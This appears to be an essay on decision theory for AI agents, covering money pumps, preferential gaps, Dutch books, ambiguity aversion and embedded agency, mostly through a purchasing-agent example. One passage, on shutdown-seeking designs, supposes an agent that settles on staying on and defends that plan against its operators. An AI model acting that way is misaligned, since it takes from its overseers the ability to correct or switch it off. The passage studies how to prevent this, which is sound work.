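Suppose the purchasing agent sometimes picks contract A, which is cheaper, and sometimes contract B, which has stricter privacy terms. It may be indifferent between them. Or it may have a preferential gap, which means that it neither prefers one contract nor is indifferent between them, and that slightly improving one need not make the agent prefer it.

We can find out which by taking $10 off the price of A. An indifferent agent will now pick A every time. An agent with a gap will prefer the discounted A to the original A, but may still pick either A or B. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg probably won't settle their choice, whereas adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars will.

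An agent has a gap between two options if some improvement it cares about doesn't settle the choice between them, even though a big enough discount might. This test also shows why having to act doesn't make an agent's preferences complete. An agent with a gap does choose between A and B, but an observer can't infer from that choice what it would do if A were $10 cheaper.

Gustafsson agrees that completeness needs some such test to have any practical content. If we relabelled all of an expected utility maximiser's ties as gaps, it would choose exactly as before and be no easier to exploit.

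The simplest pump against gaps, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, has two nodes. Let A− be contract A with a $10 surcharge. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between A and B and between A− and B.

- Node 1: keep A, or give it up and go to node 2.
- Node 2: take A− or take B.

Going on to node 2 is acceptable, since the agent doesn't prefer A to B. Taking A− there is acceptable too, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. If it does both, it has paid $10 for nothing. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each node would make both choices a quarter of the time.

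But the agent's preferences only allow this loss, whereas the candidate's preferences in the three-offer tree required paying. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing, and notes that it is a poor way to exploit someone, because the exploiter may end up only swapping B for A.

### Never taking less than it turned down

Thornley uses this weakness to argue that competent agents need not have complete preferences. He proposes that an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that turned down A at node 1 will then take B rather than A− at node 2. It has no preference between B and A−, so the policy doesn't require it to act against its preferences there.

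He also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences in any tree. This argument assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades will be on offer, and can predict its later choices and take them into account when making earlier ones.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent turned down A at node 1 and now has to choose between B and C at node 2. The policy can hurt the agent only by forbidding the option it prefers, so suppose the agent prefers B to C and the policy forbids B because the agent prefers A to B. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C. But an agent that could see at node 1 that it preferred A to both later options would have kept A, which contradicts the assumption that it turned A down. Thornley says the proof extends easily to bigger trees.

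Without foresight, the agent can turn down A and later have only worse options. Thornley attributes this loss to ignorance, not to the gaps in the agent's preferences. That seems right, because an agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake.

Gustafsson would reject the policy. Contract A is no longer available at node 2, and he thinks whether the agent could once have had it is a sunk cost that should not affect its choice. He thinks the mistake happens at node 1. Continuing past node 1 might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and cannot lead to anything better than A, so a cautious agent keeps A. This caution blocks the two-node pump but exposes the agent to a four-node pump. Let A−− be A− with a further surcharge, and let B− be B with a surcharge. Suppose the agent has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. It starts with A, and the table works backwards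 from the last offer.

| Node | Offer | If it refuses | What the cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B− | Keeps A | Either |
| 3 | B | A or B−, at node 4 | Takes B, because refusing risks B− and can't lead to anything better than B |
| 2 | A−− | B, at node 3 | Either |
| 1 | A− | A−− or B, from node 2 | Takes A−, because refusing risks A−− and can't lead to anything better than A− |

The agent accepts A− at the first node, even though it could have kept A by refusing every offer. This pump is forcing. It relies on the caution and also on the assumption that gaps are symmetrical, meaning that if a small surcharge on A doesn't settle the choice between A and B, then some small surcharge on B doesn't either.

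An agent that follows Thornley's policy also avoids this money pump. If it refused A− at node 1, it will not take A−− at node 2, and if it refused B at node 3, it will not take B− at node 4. It ends up with A or B, and no outcome in the tree is better than either.

So the disagreement over completeness is about whether an agent may use its past refusals to choose between options when its preferences don't settle the choice. The objection that this is sunk-cost reasoning has some force as a claim about rationality, but much less as a prediction about how software will behave. Engineers can easily have an agent keep a list of what it has refused, and if the agent also has foresight, the list never makes it give up something it prefers. Bales disagrees, though only in a footnote, where he suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed when the purpose is to model how an AI behaves.

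### Subagents that make contracts

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, give a different argument for completeness: a system with gaps in its preferences can gain by removing those gaps. They model the system as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade.

In their example, John and David share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. They disagree about how anchovy compares with each of the others, so the pair's preferences have two gaps. John vetoes any offer to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any offer to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they start with mushroom, they therefore can't get to pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both would prefer pepperoni.

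A contract can fix this. Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy equally often, and always receive both offers, mushroom-for-anchovy first. Under the contract, John gives up his veto on the first swap, and David tosses a coin to decide whether to give up his on the second.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Contract | 0% | 50% | 50% |

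The contract has moved probability from mushroom to pepperoni without changing the chance of anchovy, so both gain. It has also removed the troublesome gaps, because whichever way the coin lands, the pair now ranks mushroom below the other two toppings, and any remaining gap between anchovy and pepperoni works like a tie. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them.

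Thornley replies that the veto is only one way to choose when preferences are incomplete. An agent that looks ahead doesn't need a contract. It can accept anchovy because it knows that the pepperoni offer comes next, and then take pepperoni or keep anchovy, neither of which is worse than mushroom. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

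The remaining case is one in which something far-sighted sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training algorithm could do this. Thornley accepts that they might, but says this is no longer the traditional argument, in which the agent itself finds that it has to become coherent. He also shows that a designer can reduce the losses this way only if some trades are more likely than others. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved A, so choosing A is a mistake, and the other half, choosing A would have led to an improved B, so choosing B is a mistake. The chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first case instead happens 60% of the time, making the agent always choose B lowers the chance of a mistake to 0.4, and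 no other value of p makes it lower.

Wentworth's rejoinder is that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades will come. Thornley has the agent treat the uncertain future as a lottery. If a pepperoni offer may or may not follow, then accepting anchovy amounts to a lottery between anchovy and pepperoni, and the agent compares that with keeping mushroom. It is tempting to say that it must prefer the lottery, because pepperoni is better than mushroom and anchovy isn't worse. But the principle behind this thought leads to a cycle. Let A+ and B+ be slightly improved versions of A and B, and toss a coin. If an agent must prefer whatever is better on one side of the coin and not worse on the other, then:

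- it prefers B to a gamble that gives B− on heads and A+ on tails;
- it prefers that gamble to A;
- it prefers A to a gamble that gives A− on heads and B+ on tails;
- it prefers that gamble to B.

The dean could money-pump an agent that followed this principle. Avoiding dominated strategies therefore can't require following it, so the agent may keep its mushroom pizza.

### A formal rule that keeps the gaps

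Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replaces the informal policy with a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on an existing test for single choices. To apply that test, cross out every option that is worse than some other option, then cross out anything the agent regards as equal to a crossed-out option, and continue until nothing more goes. The options left are strongly maximal. The dynamic rule permits a plan at a given moment if it meets two conditions:

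- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available;
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy earlier on.

In the two-node tree, A− and B both meet condition (a) at node 2. But at node 1, B was acceptable and A− was not, because A was better than A−. Condition (b) therefore leaves only B.

The proofs assume that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference, which is a slightly weaker condition than transitivity. An agent that meets this condition, follows the rule and reasons backwards through the tree never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds for finite trees of any size, with or without chance events. An agent can therefore avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences, provided that it can represent its situation as such a tree.

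A separate worry is that the gaps in the agent's preferences might disappear in practice, so that it behaves as if it had complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling, and answers it with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have set off towards the water, and it may do so next time.

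Wentworth is not persuaded. He thinks the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan, so the rule only makes the agent complete its preferences earlier. The issue matters to him in practice because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to build agents that do not interfere with their own off switch, by giving them no preference between being switched off and staying on. If such an agent first settled on a plan in which it stays on and then defended that plan against its operators, the gap would not have prevented the interference.

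Petersen agrees that the rule alone doesn't make an agent accept shutdown, and that Thornley's proposal needs further conditions. The gaps matter because they remove one motive for interfering. An agent with a gap between two outcomes doesn't mind if probability shifts from one to the other, so it has no reason to give anything up to shift it.

The gaps also affect behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses among A, A+ and B many times, and sometimes takes A+ and sometimes B, but never A. We could fit a utility function that gives A+ and B the same value. The function gives B+ a higher value than B, and therefore a higher value than A+. It predicts that an agent choosing among A+, B and B+ will always take B+, but this agent sometimes takes A+.

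The two sides are partly answering different questions. If an agent foresees a whole decision tree and goes through it once, we can always find a utility function over final outcomes that would have produced the same moves, such as one that ranks the outcome it reached above all others. If we observe the agent making separate choices in which the same options reappear alongside improved versions, no single utility function may fit them all. Wentworth's description is adequate for predicting what an agent will do once it has committed itself. But to predict whether it would spend resources to influence which of two outcomes occurs, we need to know what it would choose if the offers were different, and gaps in its preferences affect those choices.

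The gaps can partly close when an agent meets options it did not foresee. Suppose it gives up A+ to get B, and then someone unexpectedly offers to swap B for A. It has to refuse despite the gap between A and B, because accepting would leave it worse off than if it had kept A+. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for trees without chance events. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none across groups, then its choice always stays open among at least as many options as there are groups. With three groups, for example, the best option in each stays open however many unforeseen options the agent meets.

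### The Allais choices and independence

Gustafsson's money pump exploits agents that violate Independence by making the Allais choices. In these choices, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that might pay nothing, but prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Gustafsson uses a larger top prize, but his pump works for any amounts that produce this pattern.

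The agent starts with a ticket that depends on a fair coin. On heads it becomes an 11% chance of $1 million. On tails it becomes a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The exploiter announces the following offers in advance:

- Before the toss, the agent may pay $100 to receive no further offers.
- If it declines and the coin lands heads, it may pay $200 to swap its 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $2.5 million.
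- If it declines and the coin lands tails, it may pay $200 to swap its gamble for a certain $1 million.

Assume that the agent's preferences are strong enough for it to pay $200 in either case. It then knows that it will make a swap whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, these are its overall chances:

| | $2.5 million | $1 million | Nothing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every offer | 5% | 50% | 45% | $0 |
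| Pay before the toss | 5% | 50% | 45% | $100 |
| Swap after the toss | 5% | 50% | 45% | $200 |

The swaps leave the chances exactly as they were. The agent foresees that it will pay $200 for them, so it pays $100 to stop itself. Its foresight therefore doesn't prevent a sure loss.

This pump doesn't assume complete preferences, but it does assume that the agent decides each step by looking only at what is still ahead. An agent that could bind itself to refuse the swaps would keep its money, but after the toss it would have to turn down a swap that it wants. Following Thornley's policy requires a smaller sacrifice from an agent with gaps in its preferences, because the policy only ever chooses between options that the agent doesn't rank. Gustafsson argues against this kind of resolute choice. It may be easier for a machine than for a person, since the machine's designers could make the plan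 binding.

A simpler money pump works against an agent that prefers A to B but prefers a gamble containing B to the same gamble with A in place of B. Suppose the agent holds the gamble with B and knows that if B comes up, it can swap B for A. It will make that swap, so it effectively holds the gamble with A, which it likes less. It therefore pays a fee now to remove the option to swap, though it could have kept the gamble with B for free by resolving not to swap.

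Neither pump establishes the whole independence axiom, which also excludes an agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between the two gambles, or has a gap between them. The Allais choices violate the axiom, in the form given earlier, only if the agent also has a preference between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, the two options that are combined with the common 89% chance. Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity to extend his argument to the whole axiom, and he assumes all the other axioms to argue for continuity. Someone who rejects his pump for completeness can therefore reject these arguments as well, but not the pumps against cycles, the Allais choices and the reversed gamble, which don't depend on it.

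### Paying a penny to avoid any risk

Continuity requires an agent to prefer a gamble between the best and worst outcomes to the middle outcome if the chance of the worst is small enough. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent is ordering oxygen. The best outcome is that it arrives on time, the middle one is that it arrives on time but costs a penny more, and the worst is that it arrives late. The agent violates continuity if it would rather pay the extra penny than take any risk of lateness.

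Bales points out that the agent will therefore pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of a late delivery, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. At a risk of one in a billion, it spends an average of $10 million per late delivery prevented. At one in a trillion, it spends $10 billion. An agent with continuous preferences would stop paying once the risk was small enough.

Strange as this seems, each penny buys the agent a lower risk of an outcome that it regards as incomparably worse than losing a penny. It never pays for something that it could have kept for free. Bales calls the agent "quasi-exploitable", and he doubts that a capable AI would have to avoid this. He imagines a system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, which might reasonably pay a fixed sum to lower the chance of that suffering by any amount. Such a system wouldn't be easy to swindle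 either. If a stranger demanded £100 and promised an infinite benefit, the system would consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere.

A modeller can respond by dropping continuity, and mathematicians have developed theories of choice without it. But a model with fewer axioms may predict less. Bales also takes seriously the option of keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption. This seems reasonable when no outcome has absolute priority over another. But if a designer has given an agent a rule such as "never risk a late oxygen delivery", assuming continuity excludes the absolute priority that the model needs to capture.

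### What the complete class theorem proves

The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey state which preferences fit an expected-utility model. They don't cover sure losses or establish what happens to an agent with other preferences. People often cite the complete class theorem to fill this gap because it does concern dominated strategies.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action given what the agent observes. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, no other policy dominates a policy if and only if that policy maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability.

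The purchasing agent's two contracts show how this works. Suppose that a third contract, W, splits the order between the suppliers.

| | X's supplier is on time | X's supplier is late |
|---|---|---|
| Sign contract X | 10 | 0 |
| Sign contract Y | 7 | 7 |
| Sign contract W | 8 | 4 |

Signing X a third of the time and Y the rest yields an average of 8 if X's supplier is on time and about 4.7 if it is late. This mixture dominates signing W, so, as the theorem implies, no credence makes W the best choice. If p is the probability that X's supplier is on time, W has an expected utility of 4 + 4p, which is higher than Y's only if p is above 0.75 and higher than X's only if p is below about 0.67. If W were worth 9 when X's supplier is on time, no mixture of X and Y would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for any p between 0.6 and 0.8.

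The calculation started with a number already in every cell, and the theorem likewise assumes complete and transitive preferences, from which it derives probabilities. It doesn't apply to an agent without complete preferences, so it can't show that such an agent will pursue a dominated strategy.

Thornley concludes that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems that show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky replied with what he regarded as a counterexample. He would establish transitivity by charging an agent with cyclic preferences a penny per trade. He would establish completeness by swapping goods that the agent can't compare in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, arguing that an agent with no preference wouldn't object. In his view, adding the complete class theorem would give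 at least one coherence theorem.

The attempt fails because an agent need not accept every swap. An agent that remembers what it has refused may well object to a swap in one direction, and Thornley's policy specifies when it should. The penny payments also rule out only cyclic preferences, which leaves other violations of transitivity. One can still assume that agents accept every swap they have no preference against, but the conclusion then depends on an assumption that some competent agents would not satisfy.

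Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete case of a powerful agent that is incoherent but doesn't pursue dominated strategies. He compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley replied that a rock satisfies the axioms, as something indifferent between all options.

A better case is an agent that wants more apples and more bananas but has no exchange rate between them. It prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of at least one. It therefore has a gap between any two baskets when one has more apples and the other has more bananas. If the agent also follows Thornley's policy or Petersen's rule, it never ends up with a basket worse than one it could have had. It may refuse to trade one apple for a thousand bananas, which looks foolish to someone with an exchange rate, but it loses nothing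 by its own preferences.

Some defenders of coherence reply that an agent with a gap differs only slightly from an expected utility maximiser. Thornley accepts this for an agent with one gap, but an agent with many, like the one with the fruit, may behave quite differently.

### How much a pump costs in practice

An agent that is vulnerable to a money pump loses money only if something offers it the right trades in the right order. Bales points out that an exploiter would usually have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the goods to trade. Such an exploiter may find it easier to lie to the agent, and satisfying the axioms does not protect an agent against false information.

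Removing the fault can also make things worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose an AI with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A breaks the cycle by designing a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C, so by its standards the successor would be paying for a worse outcome. The money pumps can be valid whether or not developers of real systems find such faults worth removing.

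| Axiom | What an agent loses by violating it | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity: no cycles | Pays to keep what it could have had for free, even with full foresight | Strong. The agent can escape only by acting against a preference |
| Transitivity: the rest | May lose money if it is indifferent where it should have a preference | Moderate. Gustafsson's argument assumes completeness |
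| Completeness | Nothing, if it looks ahead and never takes less than it turned down. Otherwise it may accept a worse version of what it had | Weak as a prediction about software. The forcing pump works only if the agent ignores its past refusals |
| Independence: the Allais choices and reversed gambles | Pays in advance to prevent its own later trades | Fairly strong. It fails for an agent that can bind itself to a plan |
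| Independence: the rest | Loses money only given further assumptions | Moderate. Gustafsson's argument assumes completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity | No sure loss. Pays a fixed price to avoid ever smaller risks | Weak. Nobody has found a true money pump |

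## When an agent's uncertainty fits one probability distribution

Most money pumps against the expected-utility axioms use fair coins and stated percentages, so the agent never has to judge how likely anything is. The purchasing agent does have to judge how likely X's supplier is to be late. The expected-utility model assumes that the agent holds all its uncertainty in one probability distribution and revises it in one particular way as evidence arrives. This assumption is separate from having a utility function, because an agent can know exactly what it wants and still have no definite opinion about which act will get it.

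### Betting prices that guarantee a loss

An agent's credences form a probability distribution if none is below 0, certain truths have credence 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible events will happen is the sum of the credences in each. The usual argument that credences should meet these conditions starts from betting. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) describes a set-up due to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in which the agent names a price for a promise to pay $1 if some claim is true. An opponent then decides whether to buy the promise from the agent or make the agent buy it, at that price. An agent with a credence of 0.8 is supposed to name 80 cents.

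According to the Dutch book theorem, if the agent's prices violate any of the conditions, the opponent can pick a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's credences but together lose the agent money whatever happens. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.6 that a delivery will be on time and 0.5 that it will be late would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1. According to the converse theorem, from 1955, no finite set of such bets can guarantee a loss if the agent's prices meet the conditions.

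These theorems are about prices, and drawing conclusions about beliefs requires further argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an agent can refuse to bet and, as with money pumps, may never meet anyone able to exploit it. The same prices also guarantee the agent a gain if the opponent takes the other side. The entry still concludes that, under idealising assumptions, the argument reveals a defect, because the agent evaluates its options inconsistently. That seems right, but the defect may do a working system no harm for a long time.

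### Changing credences after learning something

The model also needs a rule for revising credences. Under conditionalization, an agent that learns E and nothing more should set its new credence in any claim A to its old credence in A given E, which is Cr(A and E) / Cr(E).

Suppose the purchasing agent has a credence of 0.5 that it will hear of a port strike tomorrow, and a credence of 0.8 that X's supplier will be late given a strike. If it hears of a strike, conditionalization requires its credence that the supplier will be late to move to 0.8, but the agent plans to move only to 0.6. A bookie who knows this sells it three bets today.

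| Bet | Fair price today | If there is no strike | If there is a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if there is a strike and the supplier is late | $40 | Pays nothing | The bookie buys it back for $60 |
| $80 if there is no strike | $40 | Pays $80 | Pays nothing |
| $20 if there is a strike | $10 | Pays nothing | Pays $20 |
| Total | $90 | $80 | $80 |

The agent loses $10 either way, though it considered every price fair when it traded. An agent that conditionalized would have refused to sell the first bet back to the bookie for less than $80.

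The philosopher David Lewis devised this argument, which proves less than people often claim. To choose which bets to sell, the bookie has to know today what the agent will do tomorrow. If the agent has no plan and simply ends up with a probability of 0.6 after hearing of the strike, the bookie could not have known this in advance. So the argument counts only against planning to break the rule.

It also needs a list of things the agent might learn, of which it will learn exactly one. J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, argues that Dutch book arguments for conditionalization are invalid, partly because an agent that conditionalizes can lose money when the possible lessons overlap. For instance, the purchasing agent knows that at least one of two deliveries came on time, and it gives a credence of 1/3 each to "only the first", "only the second" and "both". It will then receive a message naming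 one delivery that came on time. If the agent conditionalizes on "the first came on time", its credence in "both" rises to 1/2, and the same happens if the message names the second. A bookie can buy a bet that pays $1 if both came on time from the agent for 33 cents, then sell it back for 50 cents after the message arrives. The agent avoids the loss if it instead conditionalizes on the fact that the message named the first delivery. It can do this only if it knew beforehand what messages might arrive and how likely each was in each case.

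### What Cox's theorem adds

The physicist Richard Cox argued for probability without mentioning bets. His theorem assumes a reasoner that assigns a real number to each claim, given what it knows. It also assumes that the number for "A and B" depends only on the number for A and the number for B given A, and that the number for "not A" depends only on the number for A. Since it makes no difference whether the reasoner first combines A with B or B with C, the combining rule must be equivalent to multiplication. It follows that the numbers are probabilities, perhaps on a different scale, such as the square of each probability.

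The proof originally had a gap. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, constructed a reasoner that meets strong versions of Cox's assumptions over a finite set of possibilities, but whose numbers cannot be rescaled into probabilities. An additional assumption closes the gap, but Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, observes that it can hold only when there are infinitely many possibilities, so a proof that relies on it does not cover a roll of two dice. Terenin and Draper instead require that the reasoner's method still work when the reasoner considers a repetition of the same situation, a requirement that dice meet.

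The argument assumes that an agent assigns one number to each claim, so even a flawless proof would not persuade an agent that assigns ranges. De Finetti's set-up has the same limitation. Suppose an agent will pay at most 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 for an on-time arrival, and will sell that bet for no less than 80 cents. Nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent with these prices, even though they don't correspond to one precise credence.

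The arguments for a single distribution therefore presuppose that:

- the agent has a fixed list of possibilities, including everything it might learn;
- it will buy or sell a bet on any of them at one price;
- it knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

### Credences about arithmetic

Whether a particular 200-digit number is prime follows from arithmetic, so an agent that knew all the consequences of its beliefs would have a credence of 1 or 0 that it is. An agent that hasn't done the calculation can use the density of primes. Near a large number N, about one whole number in ln N is prime, and the natural logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 460, so its credence should be about 1/460, or 0.002.

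One version of the probability axioms permits this answer, because it requires credence 1 only for truths of propositional logic, such as "it is prime or it isn't". But the converse Dutch book theorem then fails, because paying $2 for a bet that returns $1,000 if the number is prime is certain to lose money if the number is composite. Still, $2 is a sensible price, because an agent trading at that price would roughly break even over many randomly chosen numbers. An agent that treated its ignorance as a credence of 0 would give away bets worth about $2 each.

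The agent can also improve its credence without observing anything new. If the number ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, its chance of being prime rises to about 0.005. If no prime below 100 divides it, the chance is about 0.018. A computer can quickly determine whether the number is prime, but other arithmetic problems, such as factoring a large number, can take far longer. Conditionalization doesn't describe any of these steps, because each result already followed from what the agent knew.

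The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simpler facts that you already know, but you won't be confident of it in time. The textbook also describes a chess game between two ideal Bayesian agents, each with a single probability distribution that it updates by conditionalization. In 1913, Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. If the two agents care only about winning, they would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

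A bookie also has to do the logic to find bets that exploit an agent's inconsistencies. A commenter on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introductory essay, shows that checking whether a set of bets is a Dutch book can be as hard as checking whether a long logical formula is true in every case, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. An agent is therefore fairly safe from opponents that are no better at calculating than it is, so the threat of exploitation gives it little reason to remove its subtler inconsistencies.

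Sometimes it is better to have no credence. Hughes, in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, considers a true theorem that is extremely hard to prove. A mind without limits would believe it, but Hughes thinks that someone who cannot reliably find out should suspend judgement. The 200-digit number has a base rate, which a strange new theorem may lack. So a modeller can treat the number as a random draw from the 200-digit numbers and give the agent a credence of 0.002, provided the agent will not calculate further before it acts. Otherwise the modeller needs a theory of how credences should change with thought, such as logical induction, which assigns credences to claims that nobody has yet proved.

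Limited memory is also a problem, because an agent that only ever conditionalizes never loses confidence in anything it has learned. The philosopher William Talbott imagined someone who is 99% sure that she had spaghetti last night. She has it about one night in ten, so a year from now, when she has forgotten, her credence that she had it that night will be about 10%. She is reasonable at both times, but she can't get from the first credence to the second by conditionalizing. A software agent that loses its records between sessions has the same problem.

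### Ellsberg's urn

An agent with unlimited computing power might still lack a single probability distribution because it has too little evidence to support one. Ambiguity is uncertainty for which an agent has no single probability it is willing to act on. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known example in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and each bet on its color pays $100 or nothing.

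| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Let r, b and y be a person's credences in red, black and yellow. All the bets have the same prize, so an expected utility maximiser picks the bet more likely to win. Preferring A to B requires r > b. Preferring D to C requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No distribution satisfies both, whatever utilities the person assigns to $100 and $0.

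The choices make sense for someone who ranks bets by their lowest possible chance of winning, which is 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D. These minimum chances violate Cox's premise that the number for a claim determines the number for its negation. "Red" and "red or black" both have a minimum of 1/3, but the minimum is 2/3 for "not red" and 0 for "yellow", the negation of "red or black".

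*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that a single distribution could still fit, because people may value winning a bet with known odds more than winning the same money at unknown odds. Known odds save them the effort of working out a credence. The outcomes "$100 from A" and "$100 from C" would then have different utilities. This is the same kind of fix as adding the time to each outcome for the agent with cyclic preferences for fruit, and it also needs independent evidence that the agent cares about the difference.

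### Paying not to find out

Ellsberg claimed that such choices need not amount to "throwing away utility". Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that they do. Their general argument is easy to follow with Ellsberg's urn as an example.

Suppose the agent prefers A to B and D to C, and will soon learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, A and B both lose and C and D both win, so the agent is indifferent within each pair. If it isn't yellow, A and C both win on red and lose on black, while B and D do the reverse. If the agent would then like betting on red at least as much as betting on black, it will like C at least as much as D whatever it learns, though it prefers D now. If it would instead prefer betting on black, it will like B at least as much as A whatever it learns, though it prefers A now. In both cases,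 the agent can foresee that it will no longer hold one of its current preferences.

An agent that ranks bets by their lowest chance of winning would probably favour red, because it knows that the urn contains some red balls. Let it hold D with a $1 surcharge. The exploiter announces two offers:

1. Pay another $1 now to hear nothing and receive no further offers.
2. Otherwise, learn whether the ball is yellow, then keep D with its surcharge or swap it for C.

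The agent foresees that it will swap after the news, because C pays the same prize without the surcharge if the ball is yellow, and the agent would rather bet on red if it isn't. But for now it prefers D to C by more than $2, so it pays the second dollar. It could have kept what it had for free by refusing both offers. An expected utility maximiser would never pay to avoid free information of this kind.

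Several earlier results supported similar conclusions, and Elga and Gustafsson explain what each left open. In 1988, Teddy Seidenfeld derived a similar loss for agents that expect to choose rationally at every later point, even at points they could reach only by a mistake. In 1993, Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved that, under modified versions of Savage's axioms, an agent whose plans never change as it learns must have a single distribution. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that ambiguity-averse agents can choose dominated strategies if they make plans without foreseeing that they will abandon them, but held that agents with foresight avoid this. Elga and Gustafsson's argument covers agents with foresight, requires rational choice only at points the agent can reach without a mistake, and uses weaker assumptions about preferences. A variant shows how agents without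 foresight can be exploited.

The argument still relies on several assumptions. One is that, after learning something, the agent ignores what its bets would have paid in the cases it has ruled out. An agent could instead remember that it chose D for its known overall odds, and stick with D when it learns that the ball isn't yellow. Elga and Gustafsson find the assumption compelling, and it is a natural one about rational belief. But like the money pump against the Allais choices, the argument fails against software that commits itself to a plan beforehand.

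The argument also assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't cover an agent that responds to ambiguity with a preferential gap. Elga and Gustafsson refer such cases to Gustafsson's separate money pump for completeness, which an agent can avoid by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. So a developer should expect some pressure against strict ambiguity aversion in a system that chooses afresh at every step, but much less pressure on a system that has preferential gaps and remembers what it has turned down.

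### Agents inside the world they model

Unlike the colour of Ellsberg's ball, a supplier's punctuality can depend on what a purchasing agent believes about it. Suppose the agent publishes its credence p that X's supplier will deliver on time this month. If p is above 0.7, other firms rush to order and the supplier's chance of being on time falls to 0.5. Otherwise they stay away and the chance is 0.9. No credence the agent publishes can then be accurate. If the firms instead respond gradually, so that the chance is 0.9 − 0.4p, exactly one credence is accurate, about 0.64. Or suppose a good forecast brings in money for extra drivers, so that the chance is 0.9 when p is above 0.5 and 0.1 when it isn't. Then 0.9 and 0.1 are both accurate, and past deliveries may not favour either. The agent can satisfy the probability axioms in all three cases, but the axioms don't determine which credence it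 should have.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, treats this as one of several problems for an agent that is part of its environment. The standard theory suits an agent that is larger than its environment and could hold an exact model of it, or of every way it might be. An agent inside the environment would have to model itself too, and that part of the model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

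So its hypotheses leave things out, and they may all be false. Suppose the purchasing agent considers only two hypotheses, that X's supplier is good and that it is bad. If the supplier is good, each delivery has a 2/3 chance of being on time, and if it is bad, the chance is 1/3. The agent starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. In fact the supplier delivers once on time, then three times late, then nine times on time, then 27 times late, and so on, with each run three times as long as the last. Each on-time delivery doubles the agent's odds that the supplier is good, and each late one halves them.

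| After | Punctual minus late | Odds the agent gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 delivery | 1 | 2 to 1 on good |
| 4 deliveries | −2 | 4 to 1 on bad |
| 13 deliveries | 7 | 128 to 1 on good |
| 40 deliveries | −20 | About a million to 1 on bad |

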